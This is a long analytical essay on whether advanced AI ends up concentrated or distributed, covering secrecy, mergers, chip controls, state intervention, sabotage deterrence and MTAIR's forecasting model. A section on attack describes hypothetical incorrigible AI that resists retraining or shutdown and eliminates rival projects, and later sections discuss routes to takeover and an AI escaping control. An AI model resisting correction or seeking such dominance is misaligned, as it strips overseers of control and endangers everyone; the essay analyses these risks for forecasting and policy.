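Bostrom describes the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. This will still happen at a human pace, because people have to give notice, negotiate contracts and learn their way around a new employer. AI might even slow it down, because automated researchers don't change employers, and if they do more of the work, fewer people need to understand the whole of it. Kokotajlo was not very confident that leaks and spying would lag behind research, since new technology could make spying either easier or harder.

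Intrusion is harder to predict. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of security, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026). The third level is enough to withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished model but not the method for training the next one. Lacking the method matters less if the model can do AI research, because the thief would then have the same automated researchers as the leader, though not the leader's chips to run them on.

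Rediscovery needs no breach at all, and it sets an upper limit on what secrecy can achieve. If a secret leaks at a rate ℓ and each of *n* rivals finds the same idea at a rate *r*, it lasts on average:

1/(ℓ + *nr*)

Suppose a secret would last two years on average if it could only leak, and also two years if three rivals could only discover it through their own research. With both risks, it lasts one year on average. If everyone's research runs ten times faster while leaks stay at their old rate, the secret lasts only 2.2 months, but the leader makes 22 months' worth of progress at the old pace in that time, so secrecy is almost twice as valuable. Even faster research can't make it much more valuable, because rivals would find the idea after about 24 months' worth of progress even if nothing leaked.

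The limit disappears if only the leader's research speeds up. The secret then lasts a full year, during which the leader makes ten years' worth of progress. Secrecy is therefore most dangerous when the leader hides the method that speeds up its own research, since rivals can't use that method to rediscover anything faster.

In December 2026, rivals Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports. Both had found them within a few months, while testing unreleased models. They haven't named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. Both companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, so they evidently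 expect others to follow.

### What developers withheld in 2025 and 2026

Two reports in early 2025 warned that public releases were becoming a poor guide to the systems AI companies had developed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that safety tests just before release come too late, because a developer may already be using the model internally. Three months later, Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and called the lack of rules for this a critical blind spot.

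By the autumn of 2026 this was clearly happening at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR's November assessment describes three unreleased models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included data from newer, unreleased models.

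This gap doesn't prove that Anthropic was keeping its best models to itself. Developers need time to test and prepare a model, and one of the three may well have been Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later that month. Holding back models isn't new, since METR also identified an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released.

Anthropic's redaction of METR's assessment is the clearest case of a company withholding methods. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as thezvi points out. The redactions also limited how detailed METR's estimates of the acceleration could be, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

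McCandlish's concern about giving others a roadmap was partly about safety, since faster progress elsewhere would worsen the risks that METR worries about. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduces. The commercial reason is the same as the hedge funds', and the safety reason is close to Szilard's. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, since both would lead to the same redactions.

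METR's earlier reviews suggest that the November redactions were unusual:

- In October 2025, Anthropic showed METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).
- Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 contained no specific redactions that it asked METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains.
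- In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that it noted, it found that no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

The apparent trend towards secrecy may reflect a change in subject. The sabotage report and the assessment of agents inside companies were about whether AI might misbehave, while the November assessment was about why one company had become faster. Information about that speedup would be far more valuable to a competitor, so Anthropic might have redacted it just as heavily a year earlier.

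Anthropic also became more open to inspection during the same months. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings on risks and incidents without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact a few categories of information, including certain details of model architecture.

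The companies controlled the cryptographic discoveries even more tightly. They restricted access to the findings among their own staff and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They did tell the US government, and on 2 December the National Security Agency revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current systems, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports. The public warning helped defenders, who need time to replace vulnerable systems, but every other laboratory also learned from it that there were weaknesses to find.

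Some Chinese companies hold back their strongest models as well. Alibaba gives away the weights of most of its Qwen models but offers its top "Max" models only as a service.

### What developers published

OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. In November it published its record of pretraining losses, which let Microsoft measure how far it was behind OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai continued to release open-weight models that were only months behind the frontier.

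These disclosures are substantial, but they give competitors different things. Publishing a mathematical proof helps anyone who can read it and promotes the model that found it, but doesn't reveal how to train such a model. The loss figures show how quickly OpenAI's models improved, but the company explained the improvement only in general terms. Open weights provide much more, though a developer can publish them while keeping its training data and much of its method secret.

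The leading American companies therefore became more open about what their AI can do but stayed guarded about how they build it. The keep-or-sell comparison roughly predicts this, because news of a capability attracts customers, investors and staff, while a method for speeding up research is worth most to whoever can put the gains back into more research.

### Is faster progress the cause?

Of the evidence in this record, Anthropic's redactions best fit the theory that speed causes secrecy. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of how much faster Anthropic had become but withheld the explanation, which is the part a rival could use to speed up its own research. The timing also fits, since the redactions came a year into the measured acceleration.

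But much of the secrecy predates the acceleration. OpenAI hid most details of how it trained o1 in September 2024, more than a year before the period in which METR found that Anthropic had sped up, and Anthropic's unreleased model dates from 2022. Companies also gained other reasons for secrecy between 2024 and 2026, as the market grew many times larger, which made every method more valuable to competitors, and models became capable enough that some discoveries were dangerous to publish. Neither of McCandlish's reasons requires a short doubling time. A company in a slow but lucrative race would also guard its methods, and a way to break encryption would be worth hiding even if AI never improved again.

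OpenAI's behaviour also fits poorly with a simple link between speed and secrecy. It published its loss record just as the losses were falling faster than before, although that record mostly shows how far ahead it was. Speed and secrecy have risen together so far, but nobody has separated the effect of speed from those of money, rivalry and danger. A better test would compare the methods that a single company publishes with those it withholds. If speed itself caused secrecy, developers would increasingly withhold ideas that accelerate their own research while still publishing equally valuable ideas that only improve their products.

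## Rivals absorbed or shut down by companies and states

Leaks and copying help a follower only while it remains an independent project. A leader that can't keep its methods secret can still buy the follower, hire its staff, cut off its chips, attack it, or lobby for rules the follower can't meet. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth group these tactics under the phrase "eliminate or agglomerate laggards" and expect a race to make them more likely. They leave out the reverse case, in which a government or a follower holds the leader back.

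### What a leader gains by removing a rival

Buying a competitor can reduce the two firms' combined profit. In the Cournot model, each of *n* identical firms earns *S*/(*n* + 1)² before fixed costs. If *S* is 900, three firms earn 56.25 each. If two of them merge, their combined earnings fall from 112.5 to 100, because the third firm expands when they cut output. The merger pays only if it saves more than 12.5 in fixed costs. An AI merger might well save enough, since the merged firm could stop one of two very expensive training programmes.

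A race for one large prize supplies a stronger motive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives each laboratory this chance of winning commercial leadership:

*pₙ* = e^(−κ*Tₙ*) / Σ e^(−κ*Tₘ*)

In the paper's formula, κ sets how much a laboratory's chance of winning depends on completing the takeoff early. With κ at 0.075 a month, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The paper doesn't consider takeovers, but its formula implies that removing one of the two rivals would raise the leader's chance to 71 percent if nothing else changed. To gain as much through speed, the leader would have to extend its lead by (ln 2)/κ, or about nine months. In a takeoff that lasts only 18 months, it may be easier to raise the money to buy a rival than to gain those nine months.

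Fewer laboratories would also race less hard in this model. Each one gets the full benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. It accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

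| Laboratories | Hazard cut required per month of delay | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it. The table also overstates the case for mergers, because it assumes that each laboratory has the same compute however many there are, when a merged laboratory would have the chips of both its predecessors. Still, people who worry mainly about racing have some reason to welcome consolidation that people who worry about concentrated power would oppose.

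### Mergers, and hires that replace them

In the main mergers of 2026, no leader bought its closest rival. In February, SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal as Musk's attempt to strengthen a developer with mixed results. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) emphasises xAI's scant revenue and billions of dollars of debt. Both accounts are plausible. xAI lost its independence, but the number of competing projects did not fall, and a developer behind the leaders that might have run out of money gained a rich parent company.

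Two weaker followers, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, have also signed a final merger agreement, according to Inc. Russia, with €500 million of financing from the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Aleph Alpha had already shifted away from competing with general models of its own. Cohere's recurring revenue had reached $240 million a year by the end of 2025, a small fraction of Anthropic's. This merger looks more like a result of high fixed costs than a separate cause of concentration.

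The chip designer AMD agreed to buy World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space, for $8.2 billion in shares, according to ITPro's *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* (2026). The deal joins a developer to a hardware supplier, so it too leaves the number of frontier projects unchanged.

Large technology companies have more often hired a competitor's staff and left the company operating. According to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, Google reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the coding company Windsurf $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Google also hired Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers, but bought no shares. Microsoft made a similar arrangement with Inflection AI, Amazon with Adept, Google with Character.AI, and Meta with Scale AI.

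Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits acquisitions of assets that may substantially lessen competition. The legal scholar David T. Wong argues that a skilled team is an asset under this law, so hiring one away could count as an acquisition. Competition authorities may be moving toward this view. The US Department of Justice is reportedly investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running trained models, according to National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal*. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence and hired several executives, including Groq's founder. Press reports value the deal at $17 billion to $20 billion.

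The Justice Department's formal request for information came after the Groq executives had moved. A court can't take back knowledge that researchers have shared with a new employer, though it can order a company to sell a factory. Formal mergers give authorities more warning. The Cohere plan became public in April 2026, and regulators had not approved it when the two companies signed the final agreement months later. If research ran ten times faster, a five-month review would span about four years of progress at today's pace, and the competitor that the authorities were protecting might no longer matter by the end.

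Hiring may become a less effective way to weaken a rival once AI does most of the research.

Antitrust law can also hinder efforts to slow an AI race. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow development. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that their regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord sets no limit on speed. In the paper's model, a binding limit on all three laboratories would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If only one laboratory adopted that limit, the industry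 would get about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a limit on all three would bring.

### Chips, cloud and entry rules

A company that supplies its rivals can weaken them by cutting off supply, without acquiring them. Google and Amazon could do this to Anthropic, and so could SpaceXAI, which will be able to end one of Anthropic's largest contracts on 90 days' notice. The loss of revenue deters them now, but it may not during an AI takeoff, when 90 days could be long enough to decide the race.

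States can do the same to whole countries. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers and extended licensing to most of the world. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes options for the Trump administration's promised replacement, including a stricter worldwide system without tiers and narrower controls on Southeast Asia and other centres of chip smuggling.

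Evidence about the effect of chip controls is indirect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, apparently with far less compute. If the controls explain the difference in compute, they have so far delayed the best Chinese developers by months rather than years. But Chinese companies also have less money than their American competitors, and nobody can observe how close they would be with unrestricted access to chips. Copying may also have hidden part of the effect. In September 2026, US agencies complained about distillation, which is one form of copying.

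The controls could matter much more in a takeoff, when even a follower that had stolen the leader's model would need many chips to run thousands of copies of it as automated researchers.

Regulation can keep out newcomers even when they have chips and staff. Tests, audits and lawyers cost a small developer about as much as they cost a large one, so they add to the fixed cost *F*. In the Cournot example with *S* at 900, nine firms can cover their costs when *F* is 9, but only five can if compliance raises *F* to 25. Established companies therefore have a commercial reason to support strict rules, in addition to any honest concern about safety, and one can't tell from their support alone which reason motivates them.

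### Attack, and AI that resists correction

A company that sabotaged a competitor's data centre would commit a serious crime. Its staff might refuse to carry out the plan or report it, and its directors could go to prison, but these restraints depend on people staying in charge.

Incorrigible AI resists attempts to correct it, for example by preventing its makers from retraining it or shutting it down. Martin and Eth suggest that an incorrigible HLMI might "psychopathically" eliminate followers where a project with a controllable system would hold back. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably that another project could build an equally capable AI with different goals, and an AI with almost any ambitious goal would have reason to prevent that. Its makers might be horrified by its methods but unable to stop it.

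But whoever controls an AI can still decide to use it to attack rivals. A fully obedient AI would make such an attack easier, since it would neither refuse nor inform the police. Incorrigible AI therefore increases the danger to rivals most where the leading developer is law-abiding and so would not order an attack.

### The order of June 2026

The clearest case of a state stopping a frontier developer involved the leading developer and its own government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted relative, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The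 company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

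The government had never used export controls in this way, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. Export lawyers doubted that it had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships the model abroad. The dispute ended before a court could settle the question. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and four days later it withdrew the controls. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. Customers began to regain access on 1 July.

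Anthropic lost little of its technical lead during the 19 days. The frontier moves less than a point on the ECI in that time, and the order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid the company to train new ones. If an order stopped research when research was running ten times faster than now, the leader would lose about six months of progress at today's pace in 19 days, which is roughly the whole gap between the best American and Chinese models.

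Governments can also act quickly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of US export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order, and that none had needed to. An official who can act alone may keep up with a takeoff that would be too fast for any court or merger review. But acting this quickly weakens scrutiny. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and complained that the government had not followed a transparent process.

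The order has had lasting effects. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's later framework for frontier models is voluntary in name only. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) observes that investors had to consider the risk of the government switching Anthropic's models off again.

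American companies behind the leader answer to the same government, but Chinese developers do not. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could let Chinese competitors win. Holding back a country's leading developer therefore tends to spread capability across countries, though the government could concentrate access within its own country through its choice of partners.

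### A single national project

A government could go further and gather a country's leading researchers and chips into one project. MTAIR deliberately excludes such a project from "distributed by default". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Supporters argue that the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States must build it before China does.

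Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that premise for the sake of argument and try to show that it defeats the case for racing. If superintelligence would let one state overpower a nuclear rival, the rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have an overwhelming advantage over the rest of their country, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

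Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint as long as the other shows restraint too. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* should then hold back too if:

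10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

This requires *p* to be above 1/9, so even a 12 percent chance of restraint by the rival would be enough. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning the race alone, which is set at 2. If winning were worth 8, *p* would have to exceed one third. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice. Leaders who doubt the three dangers will value winning much more highly than Katzke and Futerman do.

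Their other difficulty is verification. They argue that states could monitor an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks less convincing in late 2026, when commercial companies use the same chips to serve customers and to automate their own research. An inspector might have to find out what a data centre was computing, not just that it existed.

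### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would stop one another by force. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that sees a rival heading for dominance would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, the state could openly attack data centres or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Each side knows this, which should deter both from trying to pull far ahead.

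The argument relies on AI projects being much easier to damage than to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spies and saboteurs could still get in during construction. A Manhattan Project for AI in the American desert would be visible to satellites, and much of its staff would have to be Chinese nationals because so many top researchers are.

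In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, treating China as the follower and the United States as the leader.

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon | A superintelligence that escaped US control could overpower both countries |
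| China then attacks, and delays US AI by at least six months | 60% | China would fear escalation, and no clear event marks the moment to strike | Vague threats can still deter, and attacks can start small |
| The US backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | The US might think China was bluffing, or spread its training over protected sites | Compute is now highly centralised, and protecting it would take years |

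Each probability assumes that the claims above it are true, so Delaney multiplies them to get about 25 percent. Raising each figure by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15 percent. Delaney also notes that China might not attack if it expected to catch up by copying, or by stealing the leader's model.

The most serious objection seems to be the lack of a clear trigger. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a laboratory can automate its research gradually, month by month. By late 2026 American laboratories had publicly reported that AI was speeding up their work, which Delaney regards as a possible but blurry red line. A rival may act too late if it waits for certainty, but striking early risks a war over what might have been an ordinary commercial product.

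Sabotage is more likely at intermediate takeoff speeds than at very slow or very fast ones. In a very slow takeoff, a follower can keep up and has little reason to attack, while in a very fast one it may not notice in time. Delaney expects a takeoff of months to years to leave China enough time to respond. At that speed, a successful attack could also change who leads, because a six-month delay would let the best Chinese developers roughly catch up.

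## Combining the factors into one estimate

A forecaster with a view on each of the seven factors has to combine those views into one probability that powerful AI ends up distributed. Averaging them won't work, because a large jump can make the other factors irrelevant for a while, and a single fact about AI, such as how hard it is to improve, can push several factors in the same direction.

### MTAIR's network

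MTAIR's diagram is a Bayesian network. For each node, such as whether leading projects keep their major innovations secret, someone has to supply a probability for each answer, given the answers at the nodes that feed into it. Software can then draw thousands of random sets of answers and count how often AI ends up distributed. MTAIR's software can take such probabilities, according to *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, but the project's posts describe only the diagram's structure and give no probability that AI will be distributed.

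The team planned to get numbers from experts later, but first wanted to make sure the experts understood the questions in the same way. It tested an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their groupings.

Several of the seven factors share inputs higher up in the network, which *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sets out.

| Input | What it feeds into |
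|---|---|
| How hard it is to improve AI near the human level | Jumps, returns to hardware, takeoff speed |
| The kind of HLMI that people build | Jumps, fixed costs, transfer of improvements, returns to hardware |
| Takeoff speed | Imitation, secrecy and, by the grouping, absorption |
| A race between projects | Secrecy, absorption |
| Whether HLMI resists correction | Absorption |

A node with seven yes-or-no inputs needs a probability for each of 128 combinations. That is too many to estimate sensibly, so a forecaster has to group the factors or assume a simple rule for combining them. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a later attempt to automate this sort of modelling, but automation doesn't remove the need to choose the numbers.

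### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and aren't a forecast.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a jump around HLMI, and that AI ends up distributed after only 10 percent of jumps. Without a jump, the outcome depends on the social factors and the remaining technical ones (fixed costs, transfer and returns to hardware). Suppose the technical factors have a 60 percent chance of favouring distribution at any takeoff speed, and the social factors have a 70 percent chance in a slow takeoff and a 30 percent chance in a fast one. Suppose also that AI then has a 90 percent chance of ending up distributed if both groups favour it, 50 percent if only one does, and 10 percent if neither does.

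| If there is no jump | Chance that AI is distributed | How often, slow takeoff | How often, fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups favourable | 90% | 42% | 18% |
| One group favourable | 50% | 46% | 54% |
| Neither favourable | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| **All cases together** | | **62% distributed** | **46% distributed** |

Adding the cases with a jump gives:

slow: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 51.6%

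fast: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.46 = 38.8%

The gap of 12.8 percentage points is the product of three terms, 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4. The 0.8 is the chance of no jump, which is included because speed makes no difference after a jump in this example. The first 0.4 is how much a fast takeoff lowers the chance that the social factors are favourable, from 70 to 30 percent. The second 0.4 is how much favourable social factors raise the chance of distribution, from 10 to 50 percent if the technical factors are unfavourable and from 50 to 90 percent if they are favourable.

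Speed hardly matters if any of the three terms is close to zero. Someone can therefore ignore speed if they are sure of a jump, expect leaks and copying to keep pace with research, or think the cost of chips will decide everything.

Because each favourable group adds the same 40 points, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

*P* = 0.1 + 0.4(1 − *j*)(*t* + *s*)

Here *j* is the chance of a jump, and *t* and *s* are the chances that the technical and social factors are favourable. Raising either *t* or *s* by 10 points adds 3.2 points to the result. Raising *j* by 10 points takes away 5.2 points in a slow takeoff but only 3.6 in a fast one, where AI was already less likely to be distributed.

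### When jumps and speed have the same cause

So far the chance of a jump has been 20 percent at either takeoff speed, but in MTAIR's network it should be higher if the takeoff is fast. If AI is easy to improve near the human level, few breakthroughs probably remain, so the last one is more likely to be a jump. Easy improvement also makes the takeoff faster. Fast takeoffs and jumps therefore tend to occur together, even if neither causes the other.

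Suppose improvement is equally likely to be easy or hard. Easy improvement brings a fast takeoff and a 35 percent chance of a jump, while hard improvement brings a slow takeoff and a 5 percent chance. The average chance of a jump is still 20 percent, but AI is now distributed in 33.4 percent of fast takeoffs and 59.4 percent of slow ones, so the gap has doubled to 26 points.

About half of the gap, 12.8 points, comes from speed itself, with the chance of a jump held at its average. The other 13.2 points come from the difference in jumps. The full set of combinations shows this split more clearly.

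| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Improvement is hard** (5% chance of a jump) | 59.4% | 44.2% |
| **Improvement is easy** (35% chance of a jump) | 43.8% | 33.4% |

Without intervention, the world is in either the top left or the bottom right cell. A forecaster who starts at 46.4 percent, the average of those two, and learns that the takeoff is fast should lower the estimate all the way to 33.4 percent, because a fast takeoff is bad for followers and also suggests that improvement is easy and that a jump may be coming.

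If a government slows down a fast takeoff, the chance of distribution rises 10.4 points, from 33.4 to 43.8 percent (bottom row). Comparing naturally slow takeoffs with naturally fast ones would suggest a gain of 26 points. The gain is smaller because slowing the work down doesn't make AI harder to improve, so the higher chance of a jump remains unless the policy also makes jumps less likely, for instance by limiting how much bigger each training run can be than the last.

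MTAIR's network is designed for forecasting. Martin and Eth warn that it is "not a causal model per se", and that an arrow means only that one answer is evidence about another. For example, their arrow from short timelines to few remaining breakthroughs isn't causal. To use the network for a policy question, someone would have to go through the arrows and keep only the causal ones.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that officials underuse forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help them judge whether a given action would change that chance. It recommends conditional questions, such as how a trend would differ under another investment or diplomatic policy.

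### Four views and the settings behind them

The four positions that Martin and Eth classify by jumps and explosions also differ over how the world economy grows after HLMI.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
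| AI distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-line formula shows what each of them has to believe, if the illustrative weights are roughly right.

Yudkowsky's answer depends almost entirely on the jump. With *j* at 90 percent, the chance of distribution is at most 18 percent, even if every other factor favours followers. Yudkowsky also expected AIs to have trouble trading what they had learned, but that barely changes the result in this calculation.

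Christiano's combination is the most demanding. With *j* at 5 percent, *t* and *s* must add up to more than 105 percent for distribution to be more likely than not. If an explosion pushes *s* down to 30 percent, *t* must be above 75 percent. Distribution is therefore more likely than not only if the technical factors strongly favour followers, or if copying and leaks speed up along with research and keep *s* from falling that far.

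Hanson rejects the explosion but still expects an economy that doubles in weeks to months. By MTAIR's rule, growth that fast should also make it hard for followers to catch up. Hanson expects distribution mostly for technical reasons: progress consists of many small improvements, and AI systems that share standards can exchange them. The sceptic needs a much lower *t* than Hanson does. At a growth rate that leaves *s* at 70 percent, a *t* of about 35 percent is enough, so AI could be expensive to build and hard to share and still end up distributed.

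The same news would therefore affect the three "yes" answers differently. Yudkowsky would have expected evidence that AI research was speeding up while copying was not. That evidence would seriously weaken Christiano's case. It would also undermine the sceptic's premise of slow growth, although the sceptic could still reach the same conclusion by adopting Hanson's technical arguments.

Differences like these also make it risky to average people's inputs. A follow-up from the MTAIR project, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put numbers on Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which concerns catastrophe and not concentration. It points out that two experts on AI risk may give 15 and 80 percent for the same question, and that the average of a product depends on how the parts vary together:

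E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

The follow-up treats its inputs as independent, so that the last term is zero, while conceding that it probably isn't.

In estimates of concentration, the last term can be large because people who expect jumps tend to be pessimistic about followers in other ways. Suppose one expert gives *j* = 5 percent, *t* = 80 percent and *s* = 70 percent, so the chance of distribution is 67 percent. Another gives 75, 30 and 20 percent, so the chance is 15 percent. The average of the two results is 41 percent, but averaging the experts' inputs before calculating gives 34 percent. The 7-point difference is 0.4 times the covariance term.

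### From distribution to a decisive strategic advantage

In MTAIR's full model, the answer about distribution feeds into the chance that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage. There are three routes:

- The first project with HLMI dominates the world before it has any real competitors.
- Several projects have HLMI, and one of them later overpowers the rest.
- Several projects with HLMI form a coalition that dominates everyone else.

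The first route requires concentrated AI, while the other two start from a distributed world. On any of these routes, governments, laws or other AI systems may stop the project or coalition. Suppose, again only for illustration, that someone gains such an advantage in 40 percent of concentrated worlds and 10 percent of distributed ones. With a 46.4 percent chance of distribution, the overall risk is about 26 percent. The government that slowed the takeoff and made distribution 10.4 percentage points more likely would reduce this risk by about 3 points.

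It is very uncertain how far ahead a project must be to take over. Hitler took over Germany mainly by manipulating its politics, without first owning much of its economy, and Napoleon built the Grande Armée when he was already conquering Europe. A project with AI that was good at persuasion might likewise need only modest resources. MTAIR therefore looks for an upper limit on the lead needed, using the case of "economic takeover", in which a project attacks and manipulates nobody but grows until it produces more than half of the world's output.

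The calculation depends on the project's starting size, how fast it grows, and how long its lead lasts. A project with 0.1 percent of world output would need about ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, to produce half of world output if the rest of the world's output stayed constant. That starting size is plausible because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at a little under 0.1 percent of world output. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no company earns as much as 1 percent.

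Economic takeover takes ten doublings, which is ten years if the project doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month. A four-month lead is enough only if the project doubles every 12 days or faster. Growth elsewhere delays takeover, because only relative growth counts. If the project doubles every month and everyone else doubles every two months, takeover takes about 20 months. If everyone grows at the same rate, it never happens.

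MTAIR makes the simple assumption that the leading project grows as fast as the whole economy will once HLMI has matured. Under this assumption, faster growth makes economic takeover more likely, unless the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same route in more detail, mainly for countries. It starts from hyperbolic growth:

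*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

This curve reaches its limit at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), so larger economies get there sooner. If two countries that don't trade start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, the larger one has 86 percent after nine tenths of the time to its limit, and 98 percent after 99 hundredths.

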